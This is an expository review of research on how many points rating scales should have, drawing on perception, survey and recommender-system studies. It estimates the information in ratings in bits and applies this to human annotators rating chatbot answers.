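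### Judging several attributes at once

People can distinguish only six or so levels of one attribute, yet they can recognise hundreds of faces and thousands of words. Miller's explanation is that faces and words differ in many ways at once. Several experiments tested this by varying two attributes independently and asking people to judge both.

| Attributes | Bits for both together | Sum of the separate capacities |
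|---|---|---|
| Horizontal and vertical position of a dot in a square | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| Saltiness and sweetness | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Loudness and pitch | 3.1 | 4.8 |

Adding a second attribute always increased the information people transmitted, but by less than they transmitted when judging that attribute alone. The largest experiment, by Pollack and Ficks, used sounds that varied in six ways, including frequency, intensity, duration and location. Each variable had five possible values, which makes 15,625 different sounds, and listeners rated each variable separately. They transmitted 7.2 bits in total, equivalent to identifying about 150 sounds without error. Six five-point ratings can carry at most 13.9 bits, so listeners transmitted about half the maximum, or 1.2 bits per rating. In a second test, the sounds varied in eight ways with only two values each, and listeners transmitted 6.9 of a possible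 8 bits.

Miller concludes that adding attributes raises the total information in people's judgments, but that people judge each attribute less accurately. Consistent with this, people in an older experiment who briefly saw a display with three attributes reported one of them more accurately if they knew beforehand which one the experimenter would ask about.

This suggests that an annotator who gives a chatbot's answer five scores may well transmit more information than one who gives it a single score, even if each of the five is cruder. But Pollack and Ficks set their six variables independently, whereas helpful answers also tend to be correct, so the five scores partly repeat each other. On the other hand, a tone lasts only a moment, while an annotator can reread an answer once for each attribute, which might avoid some of the accuracy lost when judging several attributes at once.

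People can also tell more levels apart when several attributes vary together. When Eriksen varied size, brightness and hue in perfect step, people transmitted 4.1 bits, compared with an average of 2.7 when only one attribute varied, because each attribute was a clue to the same answer. Someone who gives a text a single overall score may benefit similarly if its accuracy, clarity and organisation all merit a similar score.

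### From tones to opinions

Miller's only remarks on rating scales are that psychologists had long used seven points because they felt that finer categories added little, and that this intuition is "fairly sound" for pitch. Later writers turned the remark into a rule. In *The Optimal Number of Response Alternatives for a Scale* (1980), Cox reviews eighty years of work on the question and separates scales meant to measure the items from scales meant to measure the people answering. Ratings of chatbot answers and judgements of tones both belong to the first kind. But Viswanathan and Sudman, drawing on Cox, point out in *Maximum Versus Meaningful Discrimination in Scale Responses* (1992) that Miller's evidence concerns perception, while opinions also depend on memory.

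Viswanathan and Sudman report that in studies of rating scales, transmitted information rises with the number of scale points, though in some studies it levels off. Such gains can be misleading. Suppose 50 people rate 20 foods on a two-point scale, another 50 rate them on a nine-point scale, and the transmitted information is about a tenth of the maximum in both groups. The nine-point scale would seem to transmit about three times as much, because its nominal capacity is 3.17 times that of the two-point scale.

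That is more than one would expect if people agree only weakly about foods, with a single rating having a reliability of, say, 0.2. Under the bell-curve model, a two-point scale cut at the median would then carry about 0.10 bits about a food's general popularity, or 10% of its maximum. A nine-point scale could carry at most 0.16 bits, because errors in the ratings limit the information however finely people report them. That would be 5% of its maximum, half the fraction for the two-point scale.

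Sampling bias could account for the difference. Each group gave 1,000 ratings, so by the approximation above the bias would add about 0.01 bits for the two-point scale and 0.11 bits for the nine-point scale. Adding these amounts to the expected values gives 11% of the maximum for two points and about 9% for nine. A steady rise in transmitted information is therefore weak evidence for longer scales unless the calculation removes the bias.

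*Optimal number of response categories in rating scales* (Preston and Colman, 2000) describes two results that seem to conflict. Garner suggested in 1960 that people transmit the most information with more than 20 categories. Green and Rao found in 1970 that using more than six or seven categories adds little.

Part of the conflict is about terminology. Green and Rao ran a numerical simulation in which they varied the number of rating scales and the number of categories on each. They measured "solution recovery", or how well an analysis of all the ratings together reconstructs a known pattern, which is different from the information in one rating. When an analyst combines several scales, the rounding errors on one partly cancel those on another, so fine categories matter less.

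The rest may come from how distinct the items are. The table gives a rough estimate of how large this effect can be, showing the information about quality for two levels of reliability before rounding. The calculation treats rounding as a small extra error and spreads the scale points evenly over four standard deviations of the ratings.

| Reliability before rounding | 7 points | 20 points | Gain |
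|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.83 bits | 0.86 bits | 0.04 bits |
| 0.99 | 2.39 bits | 3.12 bits | 0.72 bits |

A 20-point scale is much better than a seven-point one when the items are very distinct and the raters are careful. For ordinary opinions, the longer scale makes almost no difference, because raters' errors are already larger than the steps between the points. Both findings could therefore be right for the items they concern.

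Results could also differ because of how researchers combine raters. Pooling the ratings would treat differences between people as noise, which would hide some of the benefit of a long scale. Analysing each rater separately would avoid this, but it would exaggerate the benefit if each person gave few ratings, and more so as the number of categories grows. A result that favours 20 or more categories is therefore convincing only if each person gave many ratings.

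#### Distinctions people can make but do not use

Viswanathan and Sudman raise a different objection to long scales, which is that people may be able to reliably make distinctions that mean nothing to them. In their example, a shopper thinks of breakfast cereals as simply high or low in calories. She may use all the points on a five-point scale consistently, but the difference between a 4 and a 5 would not affect what she buys.

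To test whether such habits affect ratings, they first had people sort products into as many groups as they liked on various attributes. In separate ratings of the same products, people used fewer scale points for the attributes on which the sorters had made fewer groups, and a further study replicated this. The way people normally think about an attribute therefore seems to influence how they use a scale. The studies do not establish that the extra distinctions are useless, which would require evidence that those distinctions fail to predict choices.

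#### Judging a long text

The laboratory results can offer something like an upper benchmark for a single judgement under good conditions. An experimenter can't draw up a table of confusions for the quality of a chatbot's answer, because that quality has no physical scale, and no one can tell annotators the right answer after each rating, as Pollack did with his listeners.

Under the bell-curve formula, Miller's average of 2.6 bits corresponds to a reliability of 0.97. Ratings without a physical standard are usually far less reliable. By the same formula, when students rated faces for Kramer and colleagues, each rating carried 1.47 bits about the student's own lasting opinion of masculinity and 0.70 bits for dominance. Raters can take in a photograph at a glance, but a long answer may be right in one paragraph and wrong in the next, and they have to decide how much each part matters before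 choosing a number.

The limit on how many levels people can tell apart is therefore unlikely to restrict ratings of text. It is above the nominal capacity of a five-point scale and well above the information that ratings of this reliability transmit. The popular argument that scales should have seven points because people can distinguish about seven levels does not work for such ratings, although seven points might still be sensible for other reasons.

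### Judging each item against the last

People can identify only a few tones, even though they can hear differences much smaller than those between the tones, for reasons that are disputed. Many theories, including Nizami's, assume that people compare each tone with memories of the tones in the set. Nizami attributes the errors to these memories becoming less distinct as the set grows. Stewart and colleagues propose instead that people keep no lasting record of absolute magnitudes. In their account, a listener judges how much higher or lower the present tone is than the previous one, and adds that difference to the previous tone's number, which the experimenter has just announced.

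Stewart and colleagues' main evidence is that previous items affect the answers. They say they know of no absolute identification experiment that seemed error-prone but lacked strong effects of this kind. In an experiment by Ward and Lockhead, people judged a sound as softer than it was after a softer sound and louder than it was after a louder one, an effect called assimilation. Items further back have a weaker effect in the opposite direction, called contrast, which fades with distance. People are also better at telling neighbouring levels apart when the sequence moves in small steps.

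The theory remains in dispute. Brown, Marley and Lacouture found in 2007 that people became more accurate after large jumps between stimuli, which the model seemed unable to explain without getting other effects wrong. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict the improvement when fitted to individual trials, but conceded that it underestimates the size. *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* presents two further experiments as evidence against relative judgement in this task. Order effects occur whichever side is right. Stewart, Brown and Chater also found strong ones when people sorted simple stimuli into categories, in *Sequence Effects in Categorization of Simple Perceptual Stimuli*.

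Suppose a rater's reliability would be 0.7 without any effect of order, and a preceding item one standard deviation better than average raises her next score by a fifth of that amount. If the items come in random order and nobody corrects for this effect, the information falls from 0.87 to 0.82 bits per rating. The size of the effect is invented for illustration, but even a noticeable effect removes little information compared with ordinary inconsistency. Someone who knows the order can recover some of the lost information by taking the previous item into account, as Garner did for loudness.

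Chatbot annotators might show a larger or smaller pull toward the previous rating than people judging tones. They aren't told the correct score for one text before rating the next, but a long text gives them more to judge by than its difference from the last one. In *Rater Reliability and Judgmental Demoralization*, Bendig (1957) studied order effects in opinion ratings by having 120 students rate lists of 30, 45 or 60 foods. Neither list length nor a food's position had a significant effect. This is mild evidence against fatigue in short sessions, but it does not rule out assimilation, which depends on the food just before and could average out over many positions.

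The order of the items matters more if every rater sees the same order. Following an excellent answer would then shift an answer's score in a similar way for every rater, and averaging the scores would not remove the shift. Shuffling the items separately for each rater avoids this.

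## Simulations and questionnaire experiments on the number of scale points

To find out how many points a rating scale should have when raters make ordinary mistakes, some researchers have simulated raters on a computer, which lets them compare each rating with a true value they set themselves. Others have given people the same questionnaire with scales of different lengths. There is fairly good evidence that five or more points are better than two or three, but much weaker evidence that seven are better than five or that longer scales do harm.

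### Simulated raters

Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer (1985), in *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories on Levels of Interrater Reliability*, simulated pairs of raters who each scored 200 cases on scales of 2 to 100 points. They ran each simulation 10,000 times and measured agreement with a statistic equivalent to quadratically weighted kappa. Agreement rose sharply from two points to three, kept rising up to seven, and then hardly changed. When raters gave exactly the same score in 60% of cases, the statistic was 0.54 with seven points and 0.59 with 100.

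This plateau is weak evidence about people, because it follows from how the researchers generated the data. They fixed the share of exact matches at 30%, 50%, 60% or 70% and kept it the same for every scale length. On a two-point scale, a 60% match rate is barely better than the 50% that two people would get by tossing coins. Matching that often on a 100-point scale would require raters to be extremely precise. The simulated raters therefore become far more careful as the scale gets longer, whereas real raters might become less careful.

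The published figures are close to what one gets by assuming that both raters use all k points equally often and that their mismatches fall evenly on all the other pairs of scores. If p is the share of exact matches, their correlation is then

r = p − (1 − p)/(k − 1)

With p at 0.6, this gives 0.20 for two points, 0.40 for three, 0.53 for seven and 0.60 for 100. The curve flattens near seven because the last term is small by then, however many levels people can tell apart.

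Under the same assumptions, the information shared by the two raters' scores does not level off as points are added. It is 0.03 bits with two points, 0.80 with seven and 3.02 with 100. (These figures are calculated from the assumptions above, not taken from the paper.) An exact match among 100 possible scores is very informative, but the correlation depends mostly on the mismatches, which are as large in proportion to a long scale as to a short one. The simulation therefore would not show that seven points are enough, even if such raters existed.

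Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, simulated 50 to 500 people answering a 30-item questionnaire, with correlations between items from 0.2 to 0.9 and scales of two to nine points. Reliability and validity improved with more points, but hardly at all from seven onwards. Lozano and colleagues recommend four to seven points. Their simulation did not model people answering less carefully on longer scales. Bandalos and Enders (1996), in *The Effects of Nonnormality and Number of Response Categories on Reliability*, also found in a simulation that the gains peaked at five or seven points.

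Using fewer scale points harms a 30-item total less than it harms a single item, because rounding errors on different items partly cancel. Suppose the items correlate at 0.2 and each is split at the median into two points. The correlation between items falls by more than a third, to 0.13, but the reliability of the 30-item total only falls from 0.88 to 0.82. A company that collects one rating per answer has no total in which these errors can cancel.

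Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, simulated raters who get worse as the scale gets longer. (A visual analogue scale is a line or slider, usually scored from 0 to 100.) They drew true values from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, added a random error, and cut the result into equal steps between −2 and 2. When the error was the same size for every scale, the match between ratings and true values improved quickly up to about four to six points and levelled off between five and ten. When the error grew steadily with the number of points, the match was best at a certain number of points, which depended on how fast the error grew.

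| Typical error with 2 points | Typical error with 20 points | Best number of points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 4 |

Sun and colleagues call growing error the more realistic assumption, and it may well be, but they chose the rates of growth rather than measuring them. The simulated raters also start out implausibly reliable. Even in the last row, the error on a two-point scale corresponds to a reliability of 0.96 before rounding, which few human judgements reach. The simulation therefore shows that a best scale length can exist, but finding it requires data on how much real people's errors grow as scale points are added.

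### One group of people, eleven scales

Preston and Colman collected data of this kind. They asked 149 people, most of them students, to choose a store or restaurant they had recently visited and rate five aspects of its service, such as promptness. Each person rated all five aspects on each of eleven scales, in random order. Ten of the scales had from 2 to 11 points, and people circled a number. On the other scale, they wrote any number from 0 to 100. Between one and three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the whole questionnaire again.

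Test-retest reliability was 0.88 with two scale points and 0.86 with three, peaked at 0.94 with eight and nine, and was 0.90 with 101. These values can't be converted into bits per rating with the bell-curve formula, −½ log₂(1 − r). For the two-point scale, the formula gives 1.53 bits, but a two-point rating can carry at most 1 bit.

There are two mistakes here. First, the formula assumes a continuous scale and gives more than 1 bit for any reliability above 0.75, so it is unsafe for two-point ratings, which can carry at most 1 bit. Second, the reliabilities seem to describe totals of five ratings. Preston and Colman explicitly use such totals to measure validity, and they give only one retest figure per scale. The total of five two-point ratings can take six values and could carry up to 2.58 bits, so 1.53 bits would at least be possible for the total.

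Their figures for Cronbach's alpha allow a rough correction. Alpha, written α below, depends on how strongly the five ratings correlate with each other, and therefore on how much of the error cancels when they are added up. If R is the test-retest reliability of the total, the five ratings have equal variances and their errors are independent, the share of error in a single rating is

e = 5(1 − R)/(5 − 4α)

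For two points, R is 0.88 and α is 0.81, so e is 0.34 and the reliability of one rating is about 0.66. The last two columns below come from this calculation, not from the paper. The bits measure information about the person's stable opinion. The two-point figure assumes a bell curve cut at the median, and the figures for the other scales come from the usual formula.

| Scale points | Test-retest reliability of the total | Estimated reliability of one rating | Estimated bits per rating |
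|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 1.10 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.84 |

The estimates suggest that a five-point rating carries about 50% more information than a two-point one. The rest of the pattern is less certain, because with 129 people, chance alone can shift each reliability in the second column by about 0.03, and none of the differences between the five-point scale and longer ones was statistically significant. The 101-point scale was significantly worse than the eight- and nine-point scales, but people also answered it differently, by writing a number. Preston and Colman conclude that 7, 9 or 10 points are generally best and that the popularity of five-point scales is "less justified", but these differences don't support so strong a conclusion.

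Extending even the slowest rate of error growth that Sun and colleagues suppose to 101 points gives a reliability of about 0.14 for a single rating, far below the estimated 0.69. This suggests that errors grow more slowly than they suppose, perhaps because people treat a very long scale as a shorter one by writing round numbers. The damage from too many points seems to be modest.

All the reliabilities are high partly because the respondents chose such different stores and restaurants to rate. About a third gave theirs an overall score of 25 or less out of 100, and another third gave more than 80.

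People also had opinions about the scales themselves, which they gave as scores out of 100.

| Scale points | Easy to use | Quick to use | Lets me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 86.6 | 17.8 |
| 5 | 83.7 | 85.1 | 63.7 |
| 7 | 82.3 | 83.5 | 69.0 |
| 10 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 76.0 |
| 101 | 74.1 | 70.6 | 79.3 |

People felt that longer scales, up to ten points, were only slightly slower to use, though this was their impression rather than a measured response time. They also felt that the two-point scale did not let them say what they thought. Preston and Colman suggest three or five points when people are short of time, because frustrated respondents may answer carelessly.

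### Varying the scale in personality questionnaires

When everyone uses all eleven scales, their answers on one may influence their answers on the next. Simms, Zelazny and colleagues (2019), in *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?*, avoided this by randomly assigning 1,358 students to groups that filled in the same personality questionnaire with different scales, ranging from 2 to 11 points, or with a visual analogue scale. Measurement was less precise with two to five points, and going beyond six gave no advantage. But correlations with outside criteria, which show whether the scores measure what they should, did not follow the same pattern.

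*The effect of varying the number of response alternatives in rating scales* (Maydeu-Olivares, Kramp and colleagues, 2009) found a similar split. In the study, 746 students answered a ten-item questionnaire about how negatively they view everyday problems, and another 426 answered a five-item questionnaire about satisfaction with life. Each student answered the same items three times in a one-hour session, with two, three and five options, and filled in other questionnaires in between. The table shows how well the items agreed with each other, and how strongly the totals correlated on average with 11 other personality and mood scores.

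| Options | Alpha, problems | Alpha, life satisfaction | Average correlation, problems | Average correlation, life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

Alpha rose clearly, but the correlations with other scores rose so little that Maydeu-Olivares and colleagues conclude that the number of scale points had no effect on them. Some rise would be expected, though, because a more reliable total should correlate more strongly with everything it is related to, in proportion to the square root of its reliability. The rise in alpha predicts an increase in the correlation from 0.36 to 0.38 for the questionnaire about problems and from 0.24 to 0.27 for life satisfaction. The observed increases are about that size but hard to distinguish from chance.

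In the same study, most of the differences in reliability disappeared when the researchers used polychoric correlations, which leave out the effect of rounding. For life satisfaction, reliability was then 0.80, 0.81 and 0.81 for two, three and five options. This suggests that people's underlying judgements were about equally consistent on all three scales, and that the short scales lost information by rounding. It is also some evidence that people don't become more erratic when they have more options, at least up to five. Two options are still worse than five for anyone who uses the actual, rounded ratings.

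The evidence on longer scales conflicts. Sun and colleagues describe an experiment from 2024 in which Haslbeck and colleagues asked people about their feelings six times a day for 14 days, on either a seven-point scale or a visual analogue scale. Answers on the visual analogue scale generally correlated more strongly with separate measures of mental health problems. One would expect the opposite if seven points were already more than people could use.

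### Why reliability and validity can disagree

Part of the disagreement arises because the statistics measure different things. Someone's answer to a question about parties reflects how sociable she is, but also what she thinks of parties in particular, whether she tends to pick extreme answers, her mood, and whether she read the question properly. The table shows which of these raise each statistic, assuming that the retest is on another day and that validity means correlation with a separate measure that isn't affected by the same answering habits or mood.

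| Influence on the answer | Internal consistency (alpha) | Test-retest reliability | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trait that all the questions measure | Raises it | Raises it | Raises it |
| A lasting opinion specific to one question | Lowers it | Raises it | Lowers it |
| A lasting habit of using the scale in a certain way | Usually raises it | Raises it | Lowers it |
| A passing mood that affects every answer | Raises it | Lowers it | Lowers it |
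| A slip of attention | Lowers it | Lowers it | Lowers it |

This is why two-option answers about life satisfaction could have an alpha of only 0.62 while people's totals correlated at 0.88 with their totals later in the same session. The five items ask about somewhat different things, but people have lasting views on them, and after less than an hour they may also remember their answers. It also explains how a scale with more options could improve reliability without improving validity. Someone who prefers extreme answers can show that preference more clearly with eleven options than with two, and will probably do so again at the retest.

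Preston and Colman measured validity by correlating total scores with people's overall rating of the store or restaurant. The correlation was 0.83 when the scale had two points and 0.89 when it had nine or 101. But the overall rating was itself a score from 0 to 100 in the same questionnaire, so people's habits in using long scales could also have raised the correlation for the longer scales. The differences were not statistically significant.

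According to Preston and Colman, Matell and Jacoby compared scales of 2 to 19 points in a well-known 1971 study and concluded that neither reliability nor validity depended on the number of points. They also suggested that researchers could collapse long scales to two or three points afterwards without losing anything. This cannot be true in general for single ratings, because merging points can lose information and can never add it. It can be nearly true for the total of many similar items, as the 30-item example showed. Alwin and Krosnick (1991) similarly object in *The Reliability of Survey Attitude Measurement* that most of this literature concerns totals or agreement between raters and provides little evidence about single questions.

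### Single questions in large surveys

Alwin and Krosnick therefore estimated the reliability of 96 individual questions about political and social attitudes, using American surveys that had interviewed the same people three times. Three interviews make it possible to separate error from real changes of opinion. Random error weakens the correlations between all pairs of interviews equally, while gradual change weakens the one between the first and last interviews most. If reliability is constant, it equals

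r = r₁₂ · r₂₃ / r₁₃

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second interviews, and so on. If neighbouring interviews correlate at 0.5 and the first and last at 0.4, for example, the reliability is 0.63, and a simple retest would have put it at 0.5.

The 96 questions had an average reliability of 0.58, which corresponds to about 0.62 bits per answer under the bell-curve formula. Among questions that used rating scales, reliability generally rose from three points up to seven, with no noticeable difference between seven and nine. But two-point questions were more reliable than three-point ones, and among agree–disagree questions, two points were about as reliable as five. Alwin and Krosnick suspect that people know which side they are on better than they know how strongly they feel. A middle option may also attract people who lean slightly to one side and then waver between the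 middle and that side from one interview to the next.

Two-point questions can have high reliability and still carry little information, because the answer gives only a direction. The comparison is also not an experiment, since nobody asked the same question with different scales. Alwin and Krosnick warn that they could not fully separate the effects of a question's format from those of its topic.

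In *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree-Disagree Scales*, Revilla, Saris and Krosnick (2009) analyzed experimental data from more than 45,000 people in 23 European countries. Interviewers asked questions about immigration and attitudes to life, then asked them again about an hour later, with randomly chosen groups receiving different scales. The researchers used the correlations between answers to divide the variation into opinion, habits of using a particular scale, and random error, and found that five-point scales did clearly better than seven-point scales.

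| | 5 points | 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability (share of variance that is not random error) | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Validity (share of the reliable variance that reflects opinion) | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Quality (share of all variance that reflects opinion) | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Bits about the opinion, by the bell-curve formula | 0.55 | 0.36 |

(The figures in bits are not from the paper.) The eleven-point scale was about as bad as the seven-point scale. Random error did not increase with the length of the scale, so the problem differs from the carelessness that Sun and colleagues simulated. The effect of personal habits did increase, and these habits can make unrelated opinions look related. Revilla and colleagues calculate that two opinions with a true correlation of 0.4 would appear to correlate at 0.39 on the five-point scale and 0.48 on the seven-point scale. The five-point figure is nearly right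 only because errors that weaken the correlation happen to offset habits that strengthen it.

Agree–disagree questions may be especially prone to such habits. Someone who thinks immigration is extremely bad for the economy might disagree that it is "bad" because the word is too mild, and someone who thinks it is good would also disagree. Revilla and colleagues expect that questions with their own answer options, such as "very bad" to "very good", would benefit from more points, but they did not have enough data to test this. Ratings of a chatbot answer's helpfulness usually have their own answer options, so the finding about agree–disagree questions is a poor reason to prefer five points to seven for these ratings.

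### Labels

The five-point scales in these surveys also had a verbal label on every point, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", whereas the longer ones had labels only at the ends, so some or all of the advantage of five points could come from the labels. Labels might help because without them people have to decide for themselves what a 3 or a 6 means.

Alwin and Krosnick found that seven-point questions had a reliability of 0.78 when every point had a label and 0.57 when only the ends did, or 1.10 and 0.61 bits by the bell-curve formula. If labels caused this difference, they would matter more than the choice between five and seven points. But the comparison involved only 13 questions, and the five with full labels were different questions from the eight without.

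Other results are inconsistent. Revilla and colleagues cite a 1984 study by Andrews in which full labels lowered reliability, and a 1997 study by Alwin that found no difference between fully and partly labelled seven-point scales. A larger analysis by Saris and Gallhofer found a small benefit. Using its estimates, Revilla and colleagues predict that full labels would raise the quality of their seven-point scale from 0.39 to 0.42, still well below the 0.53 for five points. However, the fully labelled five-point scales were only as reliable as the others. They should have been more reliable if labels helped as much as Alwin and Krosnick's figures suggest, unless having fewer points cancelled the benefit. Labels probably help somewhat, but by less than the difference between 0.57 and 0.78.

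### Judging oneself and judging other things

Most of these experiments asked people about themselves or their opinions, with one set of answers per person, so reliability measures how well the answers distinguish between people. An annotator rates many chatbot answers, and her ratings need to distinguish between those answers. If someone rates her own sociability 5 out of 5 on two occasions, she may be very sociable or may just like giving 5s, and retesting her can't show which. But an annotator who likes giving 5s will give them to bad answers as well as good ones, so anyone with enough of her ratings can detect the habit and partly correct for it.

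Reliabilities from questionnaires are therefore a poor guide to how many bits an annotator's rating carries. Respondents' habits raise these reliabilities, and people usually know themselves better than they know a text they have just read. However, the loss of validity that Revilla and colleagues found on longer scales may be less serious for annotators, to the extent that it comes from correctable habits. The loss from rounding applies in both settings, because it depends only on the scale and on how the ratings would be spread without rounding.

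A few older studies are closer to the annotator's task. According to Preston and Colman, Hancock and Klockars found in 1991 that nine-point ratings correlated better than five-point ones with objective measurements of what people were judging. They also report that Bendig found in the 1950s that raters agreed about equally well on scales of three, five, seven and nine points, and less well on eleven. The two findings are compatible if the objects in Hancock and Klockars's study were easier to tell apart, because finer scales help most with distinct items. The best number of points would then depend on the raters and what they are rating. A company could find it by giving random groups of its own annotators different scales for the same answers.

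## Studies in which people rate the same items twice

The most direct way to measure how much information ratings carry is to ask people to rate the same items again after a delay. Suppose someone gives 100 films a thumbs up or down, and does so again a month later. She likes 43 films both times, dislikes 43 both times, and changes her mind about 14, seven in each direction. Her two sets of ratings then share 1 − H(0.86), or 0.42 bits per film. As long as her errors on the two occasions are unrelated, one rating carries at least this much information about her stable opinion.

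### Films

Kluver and colleagues applied this method to film ratings from *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003). That paper studied how recommender systems (software that suggests items by predicting what each user will like) affect users' opinions. It compared three scales: thumbs up or down, −3 to +3 with no zero, and five stars with half-stars allowed.

| Scale points | Nominal capacity | Bits shared by two ratings | Estimated bits about the stable opinion |
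|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.423 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 2.58 | 0.825 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.813 | 1.25 |

The third column is from Kluver and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from the third. For the two-point scale, the calculation assumes that likes and dislikes are equally common and that errors are equally likely on both occasions. For the longer scales, it uses the bell-curve formulas, in which 0.825 bits corresponds to a reliability of 0.83.

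A six-point scale yields twice as much information as a two-point scale, and a ten-point scale yields no more than a six-point one. The six-point scale's slight lead is too small to be meaningful. Even the best of these ratings carries only about half of its scale's nominal capacity, although most people know what they think of a film they have seen.

Kluver and colleagues also simulated users with known preferences and varied the number of scale points up to about 70. The information in a rating rose with the number of points and then levelled off. The limit was higher when users had more distinct levels of preference and lower when their ratings were noisier. They found no harm from long scales, unlike Sun and colleagues, whose simulations made errors grow with the length of the scale.

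A proper test would randomly assign people to different scales, have them rate films, and ask them to rate the same films again later. In 2012 Kluver and colleagues said that nobody had done this. *Rating support interfaces to improve user experience and recommender accuracy* (Nguyen, Kluver and colleagues, 2013) describes a related experiment by several of the same researchers, which compared ways of helping people turn an opinion into a number. People rated more consistently when they saw examples of their own earlier ratings, so some inconsistency seems to come from choosing the number rather than from an unsettled opinion. However, people who see the same examples both times may also make the same mistake twice, which would make their ratings look more accurate than they are.

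#### Rating again or rating something new

Repeated ratings can improve a dataset as well as measure its noise. *I Like It... I Like It Not* (Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver, 2009) studied the noise in users' film ratings. A companion paper, *Rate It Again*, proposed asking users to re-rate items to make recommendations more accurate.

The ten-point film ratings imply a reliability of about 0.82. At that reliability, averaging two ratings of a film raises the information about it from 1.25 to 1.68 bits. The second rating adds 0.43 bits, about a third of what a first rating of another film would provide. This fraction is larger when raters are less reliable. At a reliability of 0.5, a second rating adds 0.29 bits, compared with 0.50 for a first rating of a new item.

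#### From ratings to recommendations

Kluver and colleagues also measured how much information about a user's taste reaches the final recommendation. They used data from Jester, a website where visitors rate jokes, and calculated how many bits a predicted rating carried about the user's own rating. This is again a minimum for the information it carried about the user's preference. They tried scales of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 100 points for both the input ratings and the predictions.

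Finer predictions carried more information, up to a limit that depended on the scale of the input ratings. Predictions made from ten-point ratings carried the most, but still no more than about a quarter of a bit. Merging points on a scale cannot add information, so the 100-point ratings must have contained at least as much as the ten-point ones. The prediction method presumably failed to use the extra detail.

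### Bits per second

A longer scale may carry more information per rating but take longer to use. Kluver and colleagues therefore proposed comparing scales by bits per second, the bits per rating divided by the time each rating takes. They took the times from *Rating* (Sparling and Sen, 2011), which reports an online experiment in which 348 people rated films and product reviews.

People took an average of 3.91 seconds to rate a film with thumbs, 4.09 with five stars and 5.13 with a 100-point slider. Kluver and colleagues calculated that the two-point scale yielded 0.108 bits per second and the ten-point scale 0.188, which is 74% more information per second.

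The second figure depends on an estimated time, because Sparling and Sen did not time a ten-point scale. The figure implies 4.33 seconds per rating, about the same as interpolating between the times for the stars and the slider on a logarithmic scale. The same interpolation gives 4.15 seconds for a six-point scale, or 0.199 bits per second, so it might do slightly better than either.

All these rates are too high, because Sparling and Sen divided the time spent on each page by the number of films displayed, but people rated only 56% of those films. Many had not seen the others. The comparison between scales is less affected. People rated 73.9% of all items with thumbs and 69.5% with stars. If they rated the same share with the ten-point scale as with stars, its advantage over thumbs would fall from 74% to about 63%.

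The time needed to choose a number matters less when people have to read something first. The slider took 31% longer than thumbs for films but only 10% longer for product reviews, which took about 16 seconds each. An annotator may need a minute or more to read two chatbot answers, so an extra second for a finer scale adds little to the total time. The scale with the most bits per rating will then usually also have the most bits per second.

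### Memory and changes of mind

Kluver and colleagues make two assumptions. The first is that the errors in the two ratings are independent, which fails if people remember their first answers. A moderate amount of memory does not invalidate the minimum, however, because it is normally well below the true figure. For the two-point film ratings, people would have to repeat a remembered answer for more than about two-fifths of the films before 0.423 bits overstated what one rating carries about the preference. (This calculation assumes that people are equally likely to remember any answer, right or wrong.)

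A recommender system can create the same problem by showing its predicted rating next to the film. Cosley and colleagues suspected that such predictions influence people's opinions of the film. If the same prediction appears both times, both ratings will lean towards it, and the person will seem more consistent than she would without it.

The second assumption is that people hold the same preference both times they rate an item. If people reported their opinions perfectly but changed their minds about 14 films in 100, the table of ratings would look like one produced by careless people with fixed opinions. The two ratings would share 0.42 bits in both cases, but each perfect report would carry a full bit about the opinion held at the time. A third round of ratings can help to distinguish the two cases, as it did in Alwin and Krosnick's analysis of surveys.

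With a longer delay, people are more likely to forget their first answers, but they may also change their minds, so the best delay is a compromise. Researchers have chosen very different delays. The students in Maydeu-Olivares and colleagues' study answered three times within an hour, while *Error Span Annotation* (2024), a study of machine translation, had annotators judge the same documents again after two months.

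### Chatbot answers and other texts

Few studies have asked people to judge the same AI outputs twice. The most useful one for estimating how many bits a rating carries is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which examines whether people prefer chatbot answers that draw on stored information about them. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT themselves. They could rate either answer as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same.

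Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They had preferred one answer in all 75 cases the first time. The table shows how often they preferred the same answer again, regardless of how strongly. The last two columns are calculated from these counts.

| First judgement | Same side again | 95% range for the true rate | Bits shared by two judgements |
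|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 41–74% | 0.02 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 60–84% | 0.17 |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 57–77% | 0.10 |

The overall figure fits a simple model in which each participant has a stable preference for one of the answers and reports the wrong one 20% of the time. The two reports agree if both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%), for a total of 68%. By the two-point formula, one judgement then carries 1 − H(0.2) ≈ 0.28 bits about the stable preference, but only 1 − H(0.68) ≈ 0.10 bits about the next judgement.

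These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% range for the overall rate corresponds to between 0.10 and 0.44 bits about the stable preference, and the real uncertainty is larger because all the repeats came from ten people. The difference between "slightly" and "much" is in the expected direction, but in a sample of this size it could be due to chance. The study nevertheless uses only the clear preferences to train and test its reward model, which leaves 291 of the 673 pairs in which someone preferred one answer.

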